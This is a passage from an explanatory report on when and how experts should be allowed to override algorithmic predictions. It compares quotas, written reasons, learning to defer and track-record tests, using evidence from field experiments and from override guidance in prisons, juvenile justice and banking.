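The first round is the kind of test a quota needs, but this experiment didn't include a quota. In the earlier version of the paper, Dietvorst and colleagues suggest, based on lay people without private information, that limiting the size of changes may be better than limiting their number. In the published version, they warn that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks, because large adjustments may then improve accuracy. They also say that research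 with professional forecasters would be especially informative.

### Two cuts per vending machine

Zhao and colleagues ran the only direct test with people who override a model as part of their job. They studied a Chinese retailer with more than 59,000 vending machines and about 4,000 products, where an AI system decides how much of each product to restock. They randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules: no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two downward overrides per machine. A downward override means stocking less of a product than the system recommends.

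| Rule | Stock, compared with no overrides | Sales, compared with no overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| Two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

Lower stock helps a retailer if sales don't fall, because less money is tied up in unsold goods. Workers who could override freely reduced stock, but some of what they removed would have sold. Workers with the quota cut stock about two-thirds as much without harming sales.

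This looks like a selection effect because the workers lost fewer sales than they would have if the quota had only reduced the amount of overriding and left the mix of good and bad cuts the same. In that case, lost sales would have shrunk in proportion to the cuts in stock. Free overrides reduced sales by 0.61 per cent for every 1 per cent of stock they removed, so a stock reduction of 1.28 per cent would have reduced sales by about 0.78 per cent. This benchmark serves the same purpose as the lottery in the example of 200 cases.

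However, the benchmark loss is small, so the strength of the evidence depends on how precisely the researchers measured sales. A quota that lost, say, 0.3 per cent might look harmless in a noisy experiment. It would still beat the benchmark, but the selection effect would be smaller than the headline result suggests.

Zhao and colleagues checked the workers' choices by estimating local average treatment effects, which here means the effect of an override on the products that workers actually override. One can't find this by comparing the products that workers cut with the ones they left alone, because workers may cut products that were selling badly anyway. Random assignment gets round the problem, since the groups differ only in their rule. In its simplest form, the calculation is

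effect per override = (total sales under the rule − total sales with no overrides) ÷ number of overrides

For example, suppose 1,000 products would sell 10,000 units with no overrides. Workers with free overrides cut 200 products, and sales fall by 100 units, or half a unit per cut. Workers with a quota cut 80. If each of these cuts did as much harm, sales would fall by 40 units. If sales don't fall at all, the average cut under the quota does less harm. Zhao and colleagues report estimates confirming that workers with the quota chose better products to override.

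The method is valid only if a rule affects sales solely through the overrides. Its results would be misleading if, for instance, workers who could override freely spent so long on their changes that they restocked the machines late.

A cap of two per machine could also make each cut less harmful because products in a vending machine can replace each other. If a worker cuts two of six soft drinks and one sells out, a customer will probably buy one of the others. If the worker cuts all six, several may sell out together, and the customer may walk away. The average cut would then do less harm under the quota even if the worker picked the two drinks at random. An estimate of the effect per override can't separate this from the effect of workers choosing better cuts.

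A fourth rule could have separated them. Some workers would propose as many cuts as they liked, and a computer would randomly pick two per machine to carry out. If two cuts picked by workers did less harm than two picked at random, the difference would be due to selection.

### Which workers and products gained most

The gains from the quota were largest for experienced workers, for products with high incentives and for products in their growth stage. The car-parts buyers' overrides also made money on growth-stage products. High incentives may matter because they give workers a reason to think harder about a product.

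The result for experienced workers is less expected, because years of experience made no detectable difference among the bail judges, and the most experienced IT workers in India often rejected correct advice. Experienced vending workers may know more about what sells at each machine, and so choose their overrides better when a quota limits them. They may also make more bad overrides than novices when there is no quota, in which case a quota would prevent more damage. A comparison with workers who could not override at all would help separate these explanations. If experienced workers with a quota beat that group by more than novices with a quota did, they were probably better at choosing which overrides to give up.

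Because of these differences, a firm could give each worker a different limit. Zhao and colleagues simulated a personalised policy and found that it would increase the probability of a sale by a further 9.1 per cent. No worker has used this policy, so the figure depends on assumptions about how people would behave under rules they never faced. A worker who chose well with two overrides might choose less well with four. Also, if a firm picks the rule that happened to work best for each kind of worker, some of the apparent gain will be luck unless the firm checks its choice on separate data.

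### Stock, sales and the size of the cap

The vending experiment measured stock and sales, whereas the car-parts experiments measured profits. This difference hardly matters when comparing the quota with a ban on overrides, because the quota lowered stock without reducing sales and so was better whatever a unit of stock costs to hold.

Free overrides removed a further 0.67 per cent of stock but lost 1.19 per cent of sales. They would be better than a quota only if the firm were willing to lose about 1.8 per cent of its sales to reduce stock by 1 per cent, which few retailers would want to do.

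The firm set the cap for each machine, which works better when a worker has private information about one product than about the whole machine. If a worker notices that customers at one machine have stopped buying a certain brand of tea, a single override is enough. But if the office next to the machine has closed for the summer, the worker should cut nearly every product and is allowed to cut only two, even if the overrides for all the other machines on the route go unused. A cap for the whole route would let the worker make the extra cuts, though it would also let a careless worker strip one machine.

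Zhao and colleagues tried only a limit of two in the field, so their experiment can't show whether one or four would have worked better, or how quickly the benefit would shrink as the limit rose. It also covers only downward overrides, and workers who add stock may make different mistakes. Store managers in the earlier study of automatic ordering, for example, tended to order too much.

The right limit may have changed since the experiment. Zhao and colleagues posted their paper in July 2026, but Han, one of the researchers, lists it as accepted for a conference in 2024, so the restocking system is at least two years old. A newer system might make fewer mistakes for workers to correct, or might already use some of what they know.

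### Why the results differ

The three tests with published details differ in nearly every respect that should affect a quota.

| | Test scores, Dietvorst and colleagues | Airline passengers, Dietvorst and colleagues | Vending machines, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 10 of 20 forecasts | 10 of 20 forecasts | 2 downward overrides per machine |
| Private information | None | Very little | Probably some |
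| Could people refuse the model? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Quota against free overrides | No clean comparison | Less accurate, partly because some people refused the model | Slightly more stock, but no lost sales |
| Quota against the model alone | No clean comparison | Less accurate, by a rough estimate | Less stock, no lost sales |
| Evidence of a selection effect | People kept their larger changes, which may not have been their better ones | None | Yes, though substitution between products may explain some of it |

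The most important difference between the studies is probably how much private information people had. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had almost none, so a quota could do little except limit how much their overrides reduced accuracy. The vending workers visited the machines and could learn things that were missing from the data.

The workers also had an easier choice than the laboratory participants. They could compare all the products in a machine before using their two overrides, while the participants saw one student at a time. Bail judges and call workers are more like the participants in this respect, although they have more private information.

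Tennis players seemed choosier with their last challenge, so a tight limit may improve choices even when cases arrive in sequence. But the players were not randomly assigned one or two challenges. A player with only one left had already failed once, and that failure may have made them more cautious.

Neither team tested a quota on yes/no decisions such as bail or child protection, where it could prevent more damage than it did in the forecasting experiments. Someone forecasting a number can drop ten small adjustments with almost no effect on accuracy, but each override that a quota stops a judge from making would have changed release to detention or detention to release. The effect of the quota therefore depends much more on which overrides the judge drops.

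## Would another restraint work better than a quota?

A quota and a limit on the size of each change both let the expert decide which cases are exceptions. They work badly if the expert can't tell strong exceptions from weak ones. Other restraints require better evidence from the expert, or let a supervisor, a formula or a computer make part of the decision.

| Restraint | Who decides which cases are exceptions? | On what evidence? |
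|---|---|---|
| Quota | The expert | The expert's own ranking of cases |
| Requests, warnings and charges | The expert, sometimes with a supervisor | A written reason, a warning or the cost of overriding |
| Expert opinion as an input to the model | A formula | How well past opinions predicted outcomes |
| Learning to defer | A computer | Past accuracy of the model and the experts on similar cases |
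| Discretion by track record | Selected experts | Their own judgement, backed by their past results |
| Automating confident predictions | A computer | How sure the model is |

### Making each override harder

If a planner can overwrite a forecast as easily as accept it, a vague feeling is enough to prompt a change. Paul Goodwin noted in *Improving the voluntary integration of statistical forecasts and judgment* (2000) that forecasters make unnecessary changes to reliable forecasts. One remedy is to keep the model's forecast unless the planner asks to change it and writes down a reason.

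Planners who have to write down a reason for each override may notice when they don't have one. OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of a forecasting textbook, recommends this practice because it guards against unnecessary changes. Written reasons also let a firm check later whether, for example, overrides for promotions did better than overrides for rumours.

The weakness is that people can find a reason for almost anything. A planner who counts last month's jump in sales twice can truthfully write "sales are rising". Having to convince colleagues may not help either. The textbook describes an Australian committee of government and industry experts that adjusted tourism forecasts in two rounds, each time by consensus. Its long-run forecasts for domestic tourism were still too optimistic.

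Software can also warn planners about doubtful overrides. In a 2018 thesis summary, *Effect of Override Size on Forecast Value Add*, Baker studied 703 overrides and found that the smallest quarter did little for accuracy. He then trained a classifier to predict whether an override would improve the forecast by more than a chosen amount. The classifier used the override's size relative to the random variation in sales, whether it raised or lowered the forecast, and how well the model had been forecasting that product. At a sporting-goods retailer, the classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time.

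That figure means little unless we know how many overrides were useful. If only a quarter were, a program that flagged every override as useless would be right 75 per cent of the time. Planners might also learn to make their changes bigger to avoid a warning. The classifier has no data on the reason for a change, so it may flag a change made by a planner who has just heard about a strike.

A charge for each override would let the number of overrides vary with the number of exceptions. Suppose an expert earns £10 for each correct yes/no answer and pays £4 for each override. Before the charge, an override with chance r of being right earns the expert an average of 10 × (2r − 1) pounds more than accepting the prediction, so it is worth £4 only if r is above 70 per cent. An expert who finds 25 clear exceptions in a month can override the prediction in all of them, which a quota of ten would prevent.

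But whether a charge deters experts depends on how confident they are. An expert who feels 90 per cent sure of every override will pay for them all, even if only half are right, whereas a quota would still limit them. The employer also has to pay experts for accuracy, which is hard in a court or a child-protection office. Researchers don't seem to have tested charges for overrides, so the case for them is theoretical.

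### Putting the expert's knowledge into the model

Dawes and colleagues argued in 1993 that people should "use their heads to improve their models". If clinicians think the model leaves out something important, they should record it for every case, add it to the model with a weight based on past outcomes, and see whether predictions improve. The added information can be an impression, such as how much an interviewer liked someone.

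In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that had been untreatable. They rated each slide on nine features and also rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were barely related to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings was modestly related to survival. The pathologists had noticed useful information in the slides but had not combined it well.

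Recording opinions can also show that they predict little. Dawes and colleagues report that in a Pennsylvania parole study, interviewers rated each prisoner's prospects and the board nearly always followed their recommendation. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most .06 with how the parolees did over the next year. A model based on three factors (the offence, past convictions and conduct in prison) had a correlation of .22.

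An expert who thinks conditions have changed can test that too. The modeller adds a variable that marks cases after a certain date and checks whether the other facts should have different weights from then on. The expert is then making a claim about all recent cases, which is easier to check than a claim about a single case.

This approach works poorly for facts as rare as a broken leg. One solution is to ask the expert for a single number that covers all the missing facts, so a broken leg, an inheritance and a visiting sister all go in the same column.

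In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong suggest asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information it doesn't use, instead of the usual request for their own forecast. They prove that when people make random errors, an algorithm predicts more accurately with these adjustments as an input than with people's own forecasts.

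Take a model that predicts how long operations last. Suppose that facts known only to the surgeon typically move the true time by 20 minutes in either direction (the standard deviation), and that the surgeon misjudges their effect by 10 minutes. When asked for a full forecast, the surgeon also has to weigh the patient's age and the type of operation, which adds another 20 minutes of random error. If these errors are independent and the model already knows the recorded facts, it should count this share of what the surgeon reports about the missing facts:

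share to count = variance of the true effect ÷ (variance of the true effect + variance of the surgeon's errors)

For an adjustment, the share is 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 80 per cent. For a full forecast, it is 400 ÷ (400 + 100 + 400), or 44 per cent, after the model subtracts the part it can already predict from the recorded facts. The error due to the missing facts then falls from 20 minutes to about 9 with the adjustment, but only to about 15 with the forecast. If the surgeon always weighed the recorded facts in the same way, the model could calculate the adjustment from the forecast, and asking for either would be equally useful.

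A constant bias in experts' estimates does little harm when the estimates are inputs to a model. Kwong, Noorchenarboo and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Predict How Long a Surgery Will Take*, studied 17,246 operations at three hospitals and found that surgeons' estimates were more than 18 minutes too short on average. A model that used these estimates could add the average shortfall to each one.

Goodwin (2002), in *Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts*, distinguishes voluntary from mechanical ways of combining judgement and statistics. An override is voluntary because the expert decides what to do with the model's prediction. The combination in the surgery example is mechanical, so there is no need to limit overrides, but every adjustment is treated alike. Even if the surgeon is certain that scar tissue will add 30 minutes, the model adds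 only 24. A surgeon who notices this may start to report 38 minutes so that the model adds about 30.

### Letting a computer choose the cases

In learning to defer, a computer decides which cases go to a person and which stay with the model. It usually sends each case to whoever is most likely to get it right, but this could give the best expert far too many cases. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add a limit on how many cases each person can handle:

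1. One model estimates the probability of each possible answer, and so how likely its own answer is to be right.
2. Another model uses the experts' past decisions to estimate how likely each of them is to be right about a case like this.
3. A solver looks at a whole batch of cases and finds the assignment with the highest expected accuracy that stays within everyone's limit.

Suppose an analyst has time for only one of two cases. The model is 60 per cent likely to be right about case A and 55 per cent about case B, while the analyst is 90 per cent likely to be right about A and 70 per cent about B. The computer should send the analyst case A, even though the model is less sure about B, because the analyst improves the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points on A and only 15 on B. The limit on the analyst's time works like a quota, but the computer selects the cases.

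Alves and colleagues tested the method on bank account applications, some of them fraudulent. They counted a missed fraud as one unit of harm and, in their main setting, a wrongly rejected customer as 0.057. For every 100 applications flagged for review, the harm was 4.6 units when the model decided alone, 4.0 with random assignment, 3.6 with an earlier deferral method and 3.4 with theirs. Across six settings, their method reduced the harm from errors by 8.4 per cent on average, though in one setting it did no better than random assignment.

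The analysts in this test were simulated, and their mistakes depended on the recorded facts and a model's score, so the computer could learn where they were likely to go wrong. Real experts' advantage often comes from a fact that the computer doesn't have. It may learn that social workers are good at judging families with short records, but it has no data on something alarming that today's caller described. If it assigns that case to the model, the decision won't take into account what the caller said.

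Information that the algorithm lacks may often matter. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial of student advising at Georgia State University. The trial's researchers estimate that advisers plausibly chose about two-thirds of their interventions using information from outside the algorithm.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

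Before an organisation lets experts override a model, it can test whether they know anything the model doesn't. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) groups cases that look the same to every model of a given kind, so none of those models can predict much about how outcomes differ within a group. If an expert's predictions are still related to the outcomes within a group, the expert is adding information those models lack.

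More exactly, the covariance between each model's predictions and the outcomes has to be close to zero within the group, no larger than some small number α. The researchers prove that a simple formula based on the expert's prediction then satisfies

squared error with the expert ≤ squared error of any such model − 4 × (covariance of expert's prediction and outcome)² + 2α

If the covariance is zero, the formula ignores the expert.

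They applied this to 500 chest X-rays, using eight algorithms that detect a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But for 148 patients, or nearly 30 per cent, all eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung, while the radiologists correctly cleared some of the patients. Each radiologist did better than every algorithm on these 148 patients, by a measure that gives no credit for always giving the same answer.

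This doesn't mean the hospital should let them override freely. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 didn't, which is enough to work out the hit rates.

| Radiologist | Times the radiologist said no | Right | Hit rate | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 18 | 51% | +1 |
| 2 | 49 | 20 | 41% | −9 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 53% | +1 |

All three radiologists' overrides were right more often than the 28 per cent expected from random overrides, so each radiologist could see something that the algorithms missed. But the overrides hardly helped, and one radiologist's did harm. The radiologists' opinions are more useful as evidence. When the first radiologist said yes, 79 per cent of patients had the condition, compared with 49 per cent when the answer was no. A hospital could use this difference to decide whom to re-examine first.

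The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they might do better with the patient in front of them. But the study treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth, which may favour people with the same training. The test also needs known outcomes, and it shows only whether experts have extra information about a group of patients, not which patient's prediction they should override.

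### Trusting experts with a good record

An organisation could instead leave the choice of which cases to override to the few experts whose overrides have worked, such as the 10 per cent of bail judges who did better than the model. But it is hard to tell these experts from lucky ones.

Suppose both kinds of error cost the same, so an expert needs a hit rate above 50 per cent. The organisation wants a test that an expert with a true rate of exactly 50 per cent would pass only 5 per cent of the time, while a good expert would pass 80 per cent of the time. The number of past overrides it needs depends on how good the expert is:

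| True hit rate | Past overrides needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | about 40 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 600 |

An expert allowed two overrides a month would take more than six years to make 150. A quota therefore makes it harder to find out which experts deserve more discretion, unless they also record the overrides they would have made without the quota.

Even after 150 overrides, some experts who pass will have done so by luck. If 10 experts in 100 have a true hit rate of 60 per cent and the other 90 have a rate of 50 per cent, about eight of the 10 will pass, along with four or five of the 90. If the 90 have a true rate of 40 per cent instead, hardly any of them will pass.

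With fewer data, an organisation can combine each expert's record with the group's. Dawes and colleagues describe how Donald Rubin did this in 1980 for 82 American law schools, each of which needed a formula to predict students' grades. He moved the weights in each school's formula partway towards the average across schools. This generally predicted grades better than either the school's own weights or the average weights.

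The same method works for hit rates:

estimated hit rate = group average + w × (expert's own rate − group average)

w = variance of true hit rates ÷ (variance of true hit rates + variance due to luck)

Suppose the group's average hit rate is 42 per cent and true hit rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. An expert who is right on 12 of 20 overrides has a hit rate of 60 per cent, but the weight on that record, w, is 0.45, so the best estimate of the expert's true hit rate is 50 per cent. If the expert keeps up the same rate over 150 overrides, w rises to 0.86 and the estimate to 57 per cent.

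An expert's record also depends on which cases they get. If a manager or a computer gives the hardest cases to the best expert, that expert may appear to get worse. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every expert some randomly chosen cases so that they can be compared fairly. They trained their system on about 2,900 past decisions per simulated analyst, and both it and the earlier deferral method did worse with less data.

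### Automating the predictions the model is sure of

People need strong evidence to justify overriding a confident prediction, and they often overrate the evidence they have. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested whether it is better to stop people from deciding these cases. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. The AI, GPT-4o, gave each statement a probability of being true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80 per cent of the statements given an 80 per cent probability were true.

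They first showed 1,501 people the AI's probabilities and measured how often people were right at each one. Call this V(x). If the AI decides alone, it chooses the likelier answer and is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best rule is then to automate a statement if

larger of x and 1 − x > V(x)

and otherwise to give it to a person. When the AI put the probability at 50 per cent, people were right 62 per cent of the time, so they added a lot. Below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they did worse than if they had just followed the AI.

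The researchers then tried several policies with new participants.

| Policy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People decide and see every probability | 72.3% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its probabilities | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probabilities | 74.9% |

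Nearly all the improvement over the AI alone came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the probabilities for their share of the cases made no clear difference, and helped only when they had to decide every case.

The main problem was overconfidence. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that accuracy would rise by 1.7 percentage points if people judged the strength of their own evidence correctly, but by only 0.1 points if they gave the AI's evidence its proper weight. Overconfident people would also be too willing to pay for overrides if there were a charge.

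People have less to add when the model is better. In an August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web and was right 86.4 per cent of the time. They estimate that the best rule would still leave about 14 per cent of the statements to people, but would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people saw the AI's probabilities and judged every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83 per cent. The researchers also found that adapting the rule to each person's earlier accuracy or effort would help very little, which weakens the case for giving people with better track records more discretion in tasks like this.

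The participants had a search engine but little private information, so the result is limited evidence about experts. A model with no data on the man's broken leg will still predict with high confidence that he is going to the cinema. A rule that automates confident predictions will therefore block the override that Meehl thought most justified.

### Changing the score on the screen

A gentler approach is to leave every decision with the expert and change what the screen shows, such as by showing how uncertain the score is. This can work only if experts pay attention to the score. In a field experiment by Lee and colleagues, admissions officers at a selective American university reviewed 19,545 applications, each with a score from 1 to 10. The researchers had two similarly accurate models and chose at random which one's score to show. The models gave different scores to 73 per cent of applicants.

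When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The data rule out an effect much above one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so an effect of that size would still increase their chances by about a quarter.

The experiment varied only which model's score appeared, so it doesn't show whether a warning about uncertainty would help. The officers may have used the score but sensibly ignored small differences, or they may have given it little weight, in which case a more informative display would probably change few decisions.

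### Where a quota is simpler, and where to combine it

The alternatives that use past results all need a record of outcomes, and most need someone to build and maintain software. A quota needs only a count of overrides, so a small office can introduce one in a week, even if it will never learn how its rejected applicants would have done. A quota also limits overconfident experts who would write a reason, ignore a warning or pay a charge and then override anyway.

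An organisation with more data can use a quota for the cases that the other methods handle badly. For example, it could let experts decide freely when the model is unsure and give them a small quota for overriding its confident predictions. They could then act on a "broken leg", a rare but decisive fact that the model lacks, while the quota limited how many confident predictions they changed on a hunch. In learning to defer, where a computer assigns each case to the model or to an expert, a small quota could let experts take back a few of the cases assigned to the model.

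Written reasons also work well with a quota, because a manager who can't read a hundred explanations may still have time for ten. If experts keep giving the same reason and those overrides turn out well, the modellers can add the underlying fact to the next version of the model, as Dawes and colleagues proposed. The experts can then save their overrides for facts that are too rare or too new for the model.

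## What limits do organisations set, and when does a fixed limit do harm?

American prisons, juvenile courts and banks have used scoring models for decades, and their staff have always been able to override the scores. Some of the bodies that advise or supervise these organisations have published a figure for how many overrides are too many.

### Three kinds of guidance

Prison staff score facts such as a new prisoner's offence, criminal record and age to choose a custody level, usually minimum, medium, close or maximum. In *Objective Prison Classification*, a guide for the National Institute of Corrections, Hardyman and Austin (2021) describe a "general standard" that staff should use their discretion to override the score in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, raising the custody level in about half of these and lowering it in the other half. The Institute's *Findings in Prison Classification and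 Risk Assessment*, an older brief, gives the same range.

Limits rarely include a minimum. Hardyman and Austin worry that staff who rarely override may not be using their professional judgement. The even split between stricter and more lenient overrides stops them from changing how strict a prison is overall.

They give no data to support the range. Some of these overrides may simply correct scoring mistakes. Hardyman and Austin count a scoring system as reliable if two members of staff agree on the custody level in at least 90 per cent of cases, so a second scorer could disagree about one prisoner in ten without having any extra information about them.

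The Annie E. Casey Foundation (2006), a charity that works on juvenile justice, published a guide to scoring young people after an arrest. On Virginia's form, a score of 15 or more means secure detention, 10 to 14 means an alternative to detention, and anything lower means release. The Foundation warns that the tool is undermined if staff lock up more than 15 per cent of the young people who score below the detention line. It bases its advice on 12 years of experience in more than 15 states, but it states the 15 per cent limit simply as a rule. Staff must write down a reason for each override and get a supervisor's approval, however many overrides there are overall.

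Bank supervisors are vaguer about limits. A bank usually sets a cut-off score for credit-card applicants, and its staff override it when they lend to someone below it or refuse someone above it. The FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, sets no number in the scoring chapter of its examiners' manual (FDIC, 2024; chapter dated March 2007), but warns that a high volume of overrides amounts to having no cut-off at all. In its bulletin *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another supervisor, listed "excessive overrides" among the problems its examiners had found and asked banks to track how their overrides perform. The OCC said in a news release about the bulletin (1997) that too many overrides can undermine a scoring model's integrity.

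The trade website BankersOnline reported a rumour that examiners look for discrimination once a lender overrides more than 10 per cent of scores, but said the examination procedures contain no such rule.

| Setting | Figure | Share of what? | What happens above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison custody levels | 5–15% | All classified prisoners, discretionary overrides only | The prison system reviews its scoring |
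| Juvenile detention | At most 15% | Young people who score below the detention line | The site looks for ways to lower the rate |
| Credit scoring | No official number found in the chapter or bulletin; 10% by rumour | Scored applications | Examiners may look more closely |

These figures are warning levels, not strict quotas. Exceeding one doesn't block an override, but it suggests that something may be wrong, possibly with the model. Hardyman and Austin list frequent overrides among the reasons to re-examine a scoring system. They also report that the traditional risk factors come from men's records and put many women in too high a custody level. If staff often move women to a lower level, the prison should change the scoring, since a limit on overrides would keep more women at too high a level.

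The figures also measure only how often staff override, so a prison can meet the standard with bad overrides in 6 per cent of cases and miss it with good overrides in 20 per cent.

### Actual rates are often far higher

Clark County, Nevada, tested a new juvenile detention form in 2005. According to the Casey Foundation, staff detained 73 of the 115 young people who scored below the cutoff for detention, or 64 per cent. They released only three of the 192 who qualified for detention because of their score or circumstances. Overrides in both directions made up 25 per cent of all 307 cases, so the override rate depends heavily on which cases are included.

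A report published by the Nebraska Supreme Court (2015) gives an override rate of 45 per cent for a similar tool. Voices for Children, an advocacy group, reports that 578 of the 1,191 young people detained in the state in the year to August 2014 had scored low enough for release. That is 48 per cent of those detained, which isn't comparable with the Foundation's limit of 15 per cent because that limit is a share of all low scorers. For the 578 detentions to fall within it, Nebraska would have had to release about 3,275 other low-scoring young people that year.

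Staff gave "other" as the reason for about two-thirds of Nebraska's overrides, most often because they feared the child would run away. In another 12 per cent, a parent was unwilling to take the child home. Staff who override for this second reason aren't disputing the prediction. A low-risk child may still have nowhere to go, and limiting overrides would not change that.

Prisons can also be far from the standard. The University of New Mexico's *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population* covers two groups of prisoners in February 2024. In one, 65 per cent scored for Level I, the lowest, but only 4 per cent were living at that level. In the other, the shares were 47 and 5 per cent. So at least 61 per cent of the first group and 43 per cent of the second were placed at a level that differed from their score. Some of these placements may follow mandatory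 rules, which the 5 to 15 per cent range leaves out. Hamilton and Kigerl (2016) found extensive use of overrides in Nebraska's prison classification, and placements that depended on where beds were free.

### Finding a number from recorded intentions

An organisation can ask its experts to record the overrides they would make, keep using the model's predictions for a while, and then check which were right. This is a better way to set a limit than borrowing a figure from another field.

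The Casey Foundation recommends something close to this when a site replaces an old form with a new one. Staff still use the old form to decide each case, but they also fill in the new one and note whether they would override it. The Foundation suggests first trying this with about a dozen forms to check that staff are recording everything, then collecting at least 300 cases. It warns that staff may find it confusing to say what they would do under a form that isn't in force, so they need training.

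To set a quota, the organisation would also need to know how confident the experts were and how the cases turned out:

1. For each case, the expert sees the model's answer and records any intended override, the reason for it and a confidence rating. The model's answer stands.
2. The organisation ranks the intended overrides by confidence and divides them into groups.
3. Once the outcomes are known, it works out the hit rate in each group.
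4. It sets the quota at the point where the next group would no longer pay, which with equal costs means a hit rate below one half.
5. Experts keep recording the overrides that the quota rules out, and the organisation repeats the calculation with new cases.

Three hundred cases are too few for this. If experts want to override 15 per cent of them, that gives 45 intended overrides, or 15 in each of three groups. For hit rates near one half, the margin of error is roughly

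margin of error ≈ 1 ÷ √(number of overrides in the group)

The margin of error is about 26 percentage points either way with 15 overrides and 10 points with 100. Three groups of 100 require about 2,000 cases, which a site with 3,600 referrals a year would collect in under seven months.

Suppose the hit rates in the three groups are 64, 52 and 41 per cent. Overrides in the first group clearly improve accuracy, those in the second could help or harm, and those in the third probably do harm. The organisation could start with a quota of 100 overrides per 2,000 cases, or 5 per cent. An expert who handles 40 cases a month would get two. Allowing only the first group would gain 28 correct answers, while a limit of 15 per cent would allow all three groups and gain only 14.

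The quota should then face a fresh batch of cases, because a cut-off chosen from one batch will partly fit that batch's luck.

Letting the model's answer stand also reveals some outcomes that would normally be missing. If the model recommends release and an officer would have detained the child, the child goes home and the officer's prediction can be checked. If the model recommends detention and the officer would have released the child, the officer's prediction can't be checked, because nobody sees how the child would have behaved at home.

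The test has two weaknesses. Experts may be careless about overrides that have no effect, so the organisation could carry out a few at random and tell everyone that any override might be carried out. Ignoring an override could also be dangerous, for example if it meant sending home a child who has just threatened to kill his brother. Staff need a way to act on such emergencies during the test, and the organisation should analyse those cases separately.

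### When the model fails everywhere at once

A pandemic, a new law or a recession can make a model wrong about a large share of cases at the same time. A quota based on normal months, when exceptions arrive more or less independently, may then be too low. The FDIC warns that a credit model built in years of growth may predict badly in a recession. For example, people short of money may pay secured debts before their credit cards.

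Suppose a model is normally right in 190 of 200 cases, and the quota is 10 overrides. After a shock, the model is right in only 120. Ten correct overrides would still leave 70 mistakes. Saving unused overrides from earlier months would help a little, but nobody could save enough to correct the rest.

An organisation can prepare for this with an emergency release, a rule agreed in advance that suspends the quota. If experts record the overrides they want to make, a rise in the number gives an early signal. For example, experts who usually want to override 8 per cent of cases will propose about 16 overrides in a batch of 200. If the cases are unrelated, chance alone will produce 28 or more in less than 0.5 per cent of batches, so a number that high deserves attention.

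But it shouldn't suspend the quota automatically, because experts can become alarmed together, as the less skilled bail judges did after hearing about a violent crime. A manager should look for a second sign, such as a fall in the model's recent accuracy or the same checkable reason on many of the forms. Loans take months to go bad, so a bank that doesn't yet know the outcomes may have to compare its scores with another source of data, which the FDIC calls benchmarking.

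Allowing unlimited overrides is safer in a period such as a pandemic, when the model is less accurate, than in normal times. If the model is right in only 60 per cent of cases, overrides picked at random would be right 40 per cent of the time, so an expert needs much less skill than usual to improve the results. But experts' judgement may be no more reliable than the model in a pandemic. Any suspension of the limit should therefore have an end date, and experts should keep recording their reasons and confidence.

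It is often better to correct the model for everyone than to override it case by case. The FDIC suggests that a bank facing a large and lasting change in borrowers' behaviour could lend to a narrower group, buy or build a new model, or move the cut-off score. If the change is small and probably brief, the bank may not need to do anything. Moving the cut-off treats all applicants alike and doesn't use any of the overrides the bank allows.

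For smaller clusters, an organisation could count all overrides with the same cause as one. If the vending-machine worker learns that an office has closed for the summer, and this affects 30 products, a manager could confirm the closure and count the 30 overrides as one.

### The person who comes after the quota is spent

Suppose an officer uses the month's last override on the 20th to release a teenager whose score called for detention. If another teenager arrives on the 25th with the same score and the same reason for leniency, the second teenager is detained because no overrides are left.

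Even the best plan for using scarce overrides treats identical cases differently by design. In the earlier example with one override and four cases, the best plan is to pass up a gain of 0.6 in the first case but take the same gain in the last. This hardly matters for soft drinks, but a defendant or a patient can reasonably object.

Decisions without a quota aren't consistent either. Bail judges in the same court differ greatly in how many people they release, and which judge a defendant gets is largely chance. A quota may reduce this inconsistency between decision-makers but add another that depends on the time of month. An organisation could measure whether total inconsistency falls, for example by giving the same files to several experts at different points in the month.

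Some organisations can avoid the calendar problem by deciding in batches. Hardyman and Austin allow prisons up to 30 days after admission to set the first custody level, so a prison could collect proposed overrides for a few weeks and then compare them. A bail court can't do this because it would have to hold people for weeks while it ranked them.

Another solution is to limit overrides by a standard of evidence instead of a fixed quota. If the test of recorded intentions shows that overrides help only above a certain level of confidence, or only for certain reasons, the organisation can apply that standard to every case and let the number of overrides vary. Exceeding the quota would then serve only as a warning that experts may be applying the standard too loosely. However, overconfident experts will report whatever confidence the standard requires.

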